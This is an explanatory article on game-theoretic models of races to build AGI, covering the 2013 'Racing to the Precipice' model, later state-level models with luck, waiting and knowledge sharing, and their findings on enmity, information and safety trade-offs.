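# Formal models of the race to AGI and the rise of US–China competition rhetoric

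## What is an AGI race, and what does a formal model of one contain?

An AGI race is a contest in which rival developers, whether companies or governments, try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2013 a small group of researchers has studied this contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They have mostly asked when developers who all fear an accident would still cut corners on safety, and what would let them cooperate instead. Governments began describing AGI development as a race later, and in policy debate the term now usually refers to a race between the United States and China.

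Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, Levels of AGI, treats intelligence as a continuum and requires both high capability and wide generality, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which it divides into ten equally weighted abilities taken from human psychological tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that this one leaves out the ability to act autonomously and takes no explicit position on it. The omission matters for a race because a system could pass every cognitive test and still not give its owner the advantage that competitors are racing to gain. Most race models avoid the problem by treating the arrival of powerful AI as a single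 event that everyone would recognise.

The runner-up in an ordinary product race still has a business. The argument that AGI would be different goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. If so, a small lead could grow until it produced superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report that began this modelling, assumes a large prize for the winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) does too, on the grounds that a new technology might shift power between states too abruptly for them to bargain over shares of the gain. The large prize is still an assumption, and a race doesn't strictly need a winner. In *Cooperating Against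 Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm's profit at every moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, which alone can make both want to hurry.

### The parts of a game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies open to each, and a payoff function that records how each player values every combination of choices. In a race model, the players are developers, the choice is usually how much effort to put into safety or how fast to go, and the payoffs depend on who wins and whether anything goes badly wrong. A modeller also has to specify what each player knows when it chooses, such as whether a developer knows its rival's capability, or even its own.

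Most of these games are non-cooperative, meaning that nobody can enforce a promise, so an agreement lasts only if each side would want to keep it anyway. Payoff numbers may simply rank the outcomes for one player, and they can never be used to compare one player's satisfaction with another's. But race models involve chance, so the gaps between the numbers also matter, because a developer must weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely but much better one.

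A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Modelers can find one by checking, for each combination of choices, whether any player would gain by switching alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, because all the players may prefer another combination that none of them can reach by itself. A game may also have several equilibria, and then the theory doesn't clearly predict which one will occur unless something outside the model leads the players to expect the same one.

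Three small games come up often in discussions of AI. In each game, each of two developers chooses to be careful or hasty. The payoffs below (first developer, then second) only rank the outcomes.

| First developer, second developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, careful | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Careful, hasty | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Hasty, careful | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
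| Hasty, hasty | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nash equilibria (without randomising) | Both hasty | Both careful, or both hasty | One hasty, the other careful |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by being hasty whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the exact condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the payoff for mutual defection, and S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating alone.

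In the stag hunt, both developers do best when both are careful, and a developer hurries only because it fears that the other will. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms describes the game as involving a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and therefore a question of trust.

In a game of chicken, each developer most wants to hurry while the other holds back, but if both hurry, both get their worst outcome. Each therefore has a reason to look reckless, hoping the other will give way.

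A remedy that works in one of these games can fail in another. In a stag hunt, talking may be enough, because a developer who believes its rival's promise to be careful wants to be careful too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves nothing, because a developer does better by rushing even if its rival keeps its word. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties.

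Repeated play can also help players cooperate. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at RAND, an American institute for military research, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players sometimes cooperated. John Nash replied that this did not make defection irrational in a single round. He also described how the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end. An AGI race is hard to classify as a single or repeated game, because developers choose their precautions repeatedly but a disaster or a decisive victory would happen once.

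### Arms build-ups, patent races and hazardous races

People use the word "race" for contests with quite different structures. The classic arms race is a build-up of weapons that both sides already know how to make. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described it with two equations for the armament levels *x* and *y* of two countries:

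dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the Richardson model, as Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, each country arms in reaction to the other (k and l), slows as the burden of its own weapons grows (a and b, the "fatigue" terms), and is constantly driven to arm by its grievances (g and h). The two countries' arms settle at steady levels if ab is greater than kl, but can grow without limit if kl is greater, because reaction then outweighs fatigue.

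Richardson tried this on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Florida State University's lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the calculation. Richardson plotted the yearly increase in spending against the total, and the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, which is the unstable case. However, there were only four points. Smith adds that domestic pressures alone can produce the same exponential growth, and that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this type in military spending over time.

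Unlike the races in the AGI models, Richardson's race has no finish line, and the countries in it do not strategise. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

A patent race ends when one firm innovates first. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave an early model, which Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated in *Market structure and innovation*. Firms compete for a constant, known flow of rewards that goes only to the first to innovate, and each decides once how much to invest. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modeled firms that can watch one another's progress. Under some conditions, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can pre-empt its rivals and become a monopolist almost immediately. Whether this happens depends on whether a firm that has fallen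 behind can leapfrog into the lead. A model therefore has to derive close competition rather than assume it from the word "race". In a patent race, a loser at worst wastes its research spending, and customers get the invention whoever wins.

In a race for a hazardous technology, an accident can hurt everyone, including the losers. Fudenberg and Koh identify this common disaster as the difference between their model and older work on research races. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite two precedents outside AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme released anthrax into the city of Sverdlovsk. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, while uncertainty about Germany's progress favoured speed.

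The other addition is the safety–performance trade-off, in which effort or time that a developer spends on safety lowers its chance of finishing first. Emery-Xu and colleagues write it as k = x − s, where x is a developer's capability, s its investment in safety (from 0 to 1) and k its performance in the race. If the developer wins, s is also the probability that its technology works without a disaster, so for a given capability, any increase in that probability lowers performance by the same amount. Each developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, less than 1 if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

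A simple example shows how these parts interact. Suppose two developers are equally capable, the better performer always wins, a coin toss settles ties, and a rival's victory is worth nothing to the loser. If both choose full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins for certain and its expected payoff rises to 0.9. The other can then do better than losing by choosing 0.8, and the undercutting continues until both reach zero. At that point whoever wins causes a disaster, but neither developer gains by being careful alone because its reckless rival would win. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its precautions because the others may, until all run more risk than any of them wants.

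Now suppose the developers can choose only between full safety and one fixed shortcut. If the shortcut leaves an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, a developer's expected payoff is 0.8 from taking it alone, 0.5 if both are careful, 0.4 if both take it and 0 from being careful alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it leaves a 20% chance, the payoffs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. This is a stag hunt in the slightly looser form that *The Stag Hunt* also admits, where haste yields a bit more when the other player is careful than when both are hasty. In this toy case, a large danger deters haste better than a moderate one, but only if the developers cannot approach it in small steps. The result assumes that the developers are equally capable, that the better performer always wins and that the other loses everything. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

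Fudenberg and Koh build in the trade-off without subtraction. They assume safety research advances at its own fixed pace, and the danger starts when the most capable system gets ahead of that research, so caution means developing AI more slowly.

### Companies and states

Armstrong and colleagues call the players in their model simply "teams". The players are states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and profit-maximising firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

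The same equations can describe a race between states instead of firms, but the quantities in them would mean different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier for firms that also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason to count that harm because its own population would suffer it, but it may also fear a rival's success as a threat to national security, which makes restraint harder. A government can also fine the firms in its country or enforce their contracts, while states have no such authority above them. States can hide more than firms can, as they did with the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme. The two races also overlap, because a government worried about foreign developers may be reluctant to slow down its own.

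### The literature by date

The following outline draws on Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and the works they cite on races to develop AI and other hazardous technologies. An asterisk marks works that Fudenberg and Koh class as analysis without a formal model.

- 2013: Armstrong and colleagues, with a journal version in 2016
- 2018: Dafoe*
- 2019: Askell and colleagues*; Zwetsloot and Dafoe*
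- 2020: Naudé and Dimitri; Bostrom and colleagues*
- 2021–2022: Trager and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues
- 2023: Emery-Xu and colleagues
- 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues
- 2026: de Mesquita and colleagues; the AI Futures Project; an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh; and, on 24 September, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*

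## What did the first model of an AGI race show?

*Racing to the Precipice*, the first game-theoretic model of an AGI race, is an eight-page paper. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued it as a technical report in October 2013. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow, the journal *AI & Society* had published it by July 2015. The print version followed in 2016.

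Economists had already studied AGI developers one at a time. Miller (2012), in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, examined a firm whose success might destroy the value of money, and suggested that privately controlled firms would be more likely than public ones to consider this possibility. Armstrong and colleagues instead modeled several developers in one game and calculated how much danger each would accept because of the others.

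### How the model works

Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A higher s lowers the team's score, which is c − s, but if the team wins, s is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The team with the highest score always wins, and the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adopted the same trade-off between score and safety.

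A team again gets 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. They add that the disaster need not be extinction. A complete ban on the technology after an accident would fit the same equations if it hurt every team equally.

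The quantity µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 5, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 1 in 64% of cases, so the weaker team usually can't win even by abandoning safety. If µ is 0.1, the weaker team can always make up the difference by dropping a few precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game three times: when teams know nobody's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows everyone's.

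### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the real situation of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept this case in their own model and treat it as a lower bound on what developers know.

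Since no team knows anything that distinguishes it from the others, they all choose the same safety level, s, in equilibrium. To find s, suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay at s.

1. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and such near-ties are rarer when capabilities are more spread out. The number of teams drops out of this step.
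2. Winning is worth s, because the AI works with that probability. Losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/µ.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal. This gives es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

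Safety can't go above 1, so whenever µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and there is no disaster. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Doubling µ to 2 removes the danger. With five teams and µ still 2, safety falls to 0.4. Each team now has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses less by cutting safety, while a small cut raises its chance of winning by as much as it did with two teams.

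### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', a weak team gives up little by taking a risk because it would rarely win by being careful, while a strong team would be risking a victory that it probably has already. Balancing the gain against the loss as before gives s = x/(en − e + 1), so safety rises in proportion to capability until it reaches its maximum of 1.

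With two teams and e = 1, for example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team still wins, since both follow the same rule. If µ = 2, the stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3. In general, that probability is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is less than en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

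If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the capability gap, Δ (delta), between the two strongest teams. Suppose the leader's safety level is s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth roughly s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when es = Δ, so the leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e before the second team is tempted to overtake. The leader can therefore take full precautions if the gap is at least e, but takes none if the gap is zero, because the teams undercut each other to zero safety, as in the earlier example of two equally capable developers.

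Averaging over all possible gaps gives a disaster probability of 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e. When µ is larger, the probability is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Bova and colleagues give an equivalent formula in their restatement of the model.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
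| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for a real AI race, so these results aren't forecasts. They are useful for seeing whether the danger rises or falls when one quantity changes.

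### What makes the race more dangerous

The danger always falls as µ rises, because teams have less reason to skimp on safety when it seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage.

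Lower enmity also reduces the danger in all three cases. In the table, halving it for two teams with µ = 1 cuts the probability of disaster from 0.50 to 0 with no information, and from 0.67 to 0.42 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do more about enmity, by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Better relations might also let teams agree on more safety than the equilibrium provides. Bova and colleagues later showed that a binding promise to give away part of the winnings could act like lower enmity, because it narrows the difference between winning and losing.

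Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both then take full precautions. If each team learns only its own capability, any team below the maximum takes fewer precautions, and the weakest teams cut the most. Making every team's capability public is more dangerous still, because even a very strong team will take large risks if it has a close rival.

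Public information is sometimes safer than private information, though. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the probability of disaster is 0.42 if capabilities are public and 0.56 if they are private. Low enmity also helps much more when capabilities are public. As e approaches 0 in this example, the public risk disappears, while the private risk falls only to about 0.33. Under private information, a team that raises its safety may hand victory to a weaker and less careful team whose capability it can't see. When everyone can see who is ahead, the second team can let a safer leader win.

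At a higher µ, public information is again riskier than private information. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability, and that remains fairly likely even when capabilities are widely spread. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 0.03 with private information and 0.10 with public information.

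Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share information about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and keep it secret when either is higher. They admit that secrecy could hinder the trust-building they also recommend. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and in the no-information and public cases it never makes the race safer. With private information, it can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.03 to about 0.01, because it becomes less likely that all the teams are weak. At µ = 1, the same change raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72.

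Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

The argument for merging is weaker than it looks, because the model treats a merger only as the removal of one team. It doesn't pool the partners' staff or computers, or let the merged team become stronger than either was before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) models the division of resources directly and finds that a more fragmented industry shifts more of a fixed pool of resources towards speed. That also favours fewer developers, but for a different reason.

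### How much depends on the assumptions

Each team chooses its safety level once, so the model can't represent a team that holds back to see whether its rival will do the same, or one that breaks a promise and faces retaliation. Armstrong and colleagues say that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but the model doesn't include this process.

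Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the 2013 model doesn't address observability or coordination over time. In their model, two firms can stop at any moment, and being able to watch each other helps them. A firm that stops once the danger is high enough knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. These firms learn what their rival is doing, whereas the teams in the 2013 model learn only what their rivals are capable of. The 2013 finding that teams are safer not knowing each other's capabilities is therefore no reason to oppose inspections of how developers behave.

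One early reader made a related objection to the idea that teams are safer not knowing their own capability. A laboratory's precautions may change greatly during a race, and its leaders might become much more careful if they learned that their next system could be catastrophic. The model leaves this possibility out. In it, a team that learns its own capability learns how likely it is to win but nothing new about the danger, and even the strongest team never takes more precautions than it would have taken without that knowledge.

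The model also has a single prize at a known finishing line. *IAEA Solution* (2022) groups it with other "static models with finite, known endpoints". Real developers can earn money from each system they build, so they have reasons to stay ahead throughout, and a team that loses one round may still be in business for the next. Repeated rewards could make a race more intense, since there is always something to win, or less desperate, since no single loss is final, but the 2013 model doesn't show which.

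The public-information result depends mainly on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. A team that is slightly ahead is as sure to win as one that is far ahead, so when two teams are close, a tiny cut in safety can change the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", because research involves luck. In their model, the chance of winning rises smoothly with performance, and certain victory is an extreme case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly includes a measure of technological uncertainty, and as it approaches zero, even the smallest advantage becomes enough to guarantee a win.

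Every team in the model also feels the same enmity towards every other, at a level no higher than 1, which leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmities could differ. In a race between companies from hostile countries, a developer might not mind losing to a domestic competitor but dread losing to a foreign one. The derivation for public information suggests that such differences would matter, because with two teams the leader's safety depends on the second team's enmity, not the leader's own. A leader with no ill will would still have to cut corners if its rival was afraid of losing to it.

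Finally, safety precautions in the model can only slow a team down, though they raise the chance that victory will be worth having. Bostrom's description of the model in his book *Superintelligence* could suggest that precautions have no benefit to the team. *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group that discussed the book in March 2015, points out that if this were true, nobody would take any precautions even without competitors.

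The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same notes, doubted that safety and performance conflict as neatly as the model assumes. Customers might reward responsible companies, and solving near-term safety problems might be part of making a product that sells. He argued that safety and capability could support each other if AI came to depend on long and frequent interaction with people. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for "probing assumptions and inspiring the development of richer models".

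The equations can accommodate a milder version of this objection, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by only half a unit. In the no-information case, this has the same effect as doubling µ, so for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. If safety improved performance, there would be no race to the bottom, because a team would get ahead by being more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other.

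A member of the reading group replied that Brundage's point had little practical importance, because developers who already have good reasons to be safe need no help. The member argued that people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage safety. That is a fair defence of studying the trade-off, but it doesn't show how often developers face it. Precautions that make a chatbot more reliable probably help to sell it, but months of extra testing would still delay its release.

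## How did models of races between states change the answer?

In the 2013 model, the best performer always wins, each team chooses its precautions once, and teams cannot make deals. Three papers from 2022 and 2023, all co-authored by the political scientist Robert Trager, drop these assumptions and treat the racers as states. Some conclusions of the 2013 model survive, but others, such as the danger of a close race, hold only under certain conditions.

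Only one of the three papers, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, has passed peer review. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. The other two are drafts marked "Preliminary" on the title page. The Centre for the Governance of AI's publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, classes the draft on knowledge sharing as a journal article but names no journal.

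### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the capability, safety and enmity (e) of the 2013 model, but let luck help decide the winner. If two states have performance k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety), the first state's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead in performance results in victory. If m is 0, each side wins half the time. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early on, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one.

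Decisiveness (m) determines how much a state gains by cutting corners on safety. If two states are equally capable and equally careful, and one lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% at m = 1, but to 73% at m = 10. The extra danger if it wins is the same in both cases. When neither state knows its own capability, and both e and µ (the spread of capabilities) are 1, the 2013 model gives a 50% risk of disaster. Adding luck lowers that risk to 42% at m = 10, 31% at m = 5 and zero at m = 2.

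Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they show only that risk is higher at the maximum level of decisiveness than at the minimum. In their simulations of that case, risk falls slightly once decisiveness (m) passes about 20.

### When openness is safer than secrecy

As in the 2013 model, public information makes states more careful if they are far apart in capability and less careful if they are almost level. How much less depends heavily on decisiveness, m. If two states know they are exactly equal and have chosen the same safety level, s, one that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by εm/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the expected gain is εmes/4. The expected cost is ε/2, because half the time the state would have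 won anyway and now has a slightly more dangerous technology. Setting the two equal gives s = 2/(em), up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1, safety is 0.2 at m = 10, 0.4 at m = 5 and 1 at m = 2, so near-ties become much safer as decisiveness falls.

When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states instead. The eventual winner and loser usually differ a good deal in capability, so a moderate fall in m does little to change who wins. States raise their safety only slowly as m falls. If m falls far enough, public information becomes safer than private information.

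With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. Even above 6, the difference can be small. As m grows without limit, the 2013 model's formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases at these values.

One finding from 2013 holds at every level of decisiveness: states are at least as safe when none knows any state's capability, even its own, as when each knows only its own. This has little practical use, because a government can hardly forget what its laboratories can do.

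### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States didn't know the true number and built quickly. In 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about capabilities might have prevented this race. In the satellite race, however, information sped up the competition. Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States accelerated its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

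The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon. It then spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fears that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

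These cases show how the model could apply but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. They concede that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. In the bomb example, the United States had entered the war by 1942, so enmity and decisiveness rose together, and either could explain the change.

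They also warn about hype. A government that wrongly believes progress is fast and certain will overestimate the benefit of cutting corners. Their model can't show the effects of such a mistake, because it assumes that both states know the true value of m. They suggest a version in which each state has its own view of m, so a state might cut corners only because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

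### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In the model so far, only the winner's technology is dangerous. But the losing state may also run risky tests during the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. The winner's weight, γ (gamma), ranges from 1, where only the winner's safety matters, down to 0.5, where both matter equally.

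Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous. In the example above with e = 1, µ = 1, m = 10 and unknown capabilities, moving γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 71%. Part of each state's spending on safety now protects a rival's victory instead of its own, so each spends less. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with pollution. They say countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides because a country keeps more of the benefit from its own sulphur cuts. When states know their own capability, giving the loser more weight also adds risk because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful state.

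As in the 2013 model, higher enmity never makes states more careful. Enmity here depends on both hostility and how much the technology would change the balance of power, so even bitter rivals have little reason to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet. But if a race is highly decisive and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the danger can approach its maximum even when enmity is low.

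A state can also become less careful when its rival cares less about disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disaster than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer safety precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The assumption comes from research on military casualties and may not apply to technology, but the result would hold for any rival that cared less about disaster.

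### Waiting, deploying safely or gambling

A real state can also wait until it understands a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this with three levels of knowledge. In every period, each state below the top level chooses whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows, and then has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

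A state at level 1 can deploy only one version, which is at the limit of what the state understands. A state at level 2 can deploy a version of similar power more safely, or a stronger version at the limit of its own knowledge. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of failure or disaster. An attempt below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster or simply fail, in which case the race goes on. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first.

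With values from one of their examples, and a 16% risk of disaster for any version at the limit of a state's knowledge, a state that goes first has these chances:

| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, only version | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Level 2, safer version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Level 2, strongest version | 79% | 16% | 5% |

Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. If two states at level 2 both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −e/2. If one deploys the safer version instead, it has a probability p of ending the race and avoiding the risk of losing, and a smaller probability d of ending the race with a disaster. Waiting is therefore stable only if pe/2 is no more than d. If enmity or the power of the weaker technology is low enough, both states can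 hold back until one has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.

As enmity or p increases, tied states start to deploy the safer version. A laggard at level 1 still waits because its only version is too dangerous. It competes only if it catches up. In this range, a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one.

At still higher values, the laggard gambles on its crude version, which has some chance of winning, because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a safer version, so a close race becomes safer than an unequal one. This is the reverse of the 2013 model with public information, where the leader is most careless when its rival is close. In that model, catching up makes a rival more threatening but doesn't make it better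 at safety.

In the example Stafford and colleagues use to map these regions, each attempt by the gambling laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and less than a 4% chance of winning. That makes sense only for a state that sees its rival's victory as not much better than a disaster. They caution against concluding that other countries should help the laggard catch up or push the leader further ahead. Building trust, or giving both sides reasons not to deploy, may work better.

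### How a safety improvement can backfire

If a dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had avoided using it may decide to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. As in the table, the safer version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the strongest version a state has carries a risk above about 20%, both states can hold back, and they use only the safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys the safer version, and tied states deploy the strongest. Below about 17%, both states deploy the strongest version they have at every stage.

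If researchers cut that risk from 21% to 16%, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17% under the model's rules. Further cuts lower that probability, because the states are already using the technology. But even if researchers brought the risk down almost to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the probability of disaster would still be about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

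The effect is more likely between states that are only mildly hostile. Bitter rivals will often deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer prevents some disasters. Even so, higher enmity either raises the total risk or leaves it unchanged across the range of values that Stafford and colleagues examine.

Stafford and colleagues apply the argument to fully autonomous weapons. In 2022, they wrote that major powers had refrained from fielding such weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings would reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

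That advice is strong for a model with three knowledge levels, where behaviour changes in sudden jumps. The model also counts only disasters that happen before the race ends, and leaves out any other benefit of a safer technology. Stafford and colleagues report that their main results hold with more than two racers, with accidents that mostly harm the state responsible, and without a perfectly safe top level. They don't claim to know where any real technology sits relative to the thresholds, and without knowing this, nobody can tell in advance whether a particular safety result would help or backfire.

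Where the model has several equilibria, the reported totals are for the one with the least risk. Real states might fail to coordinate on it, so the totals are best cases.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

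In this model, states pay for research in each period and may make a discovery, cause an accident that harms both states, or do both. A discovery brings everyday benefits. A state keeps all of them while only it has the knowledge, and splits them with its rival once both have it. Any discovery might also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and is the model's equivalent of AGI. The first state to reach it gains from then on, and the other loses.

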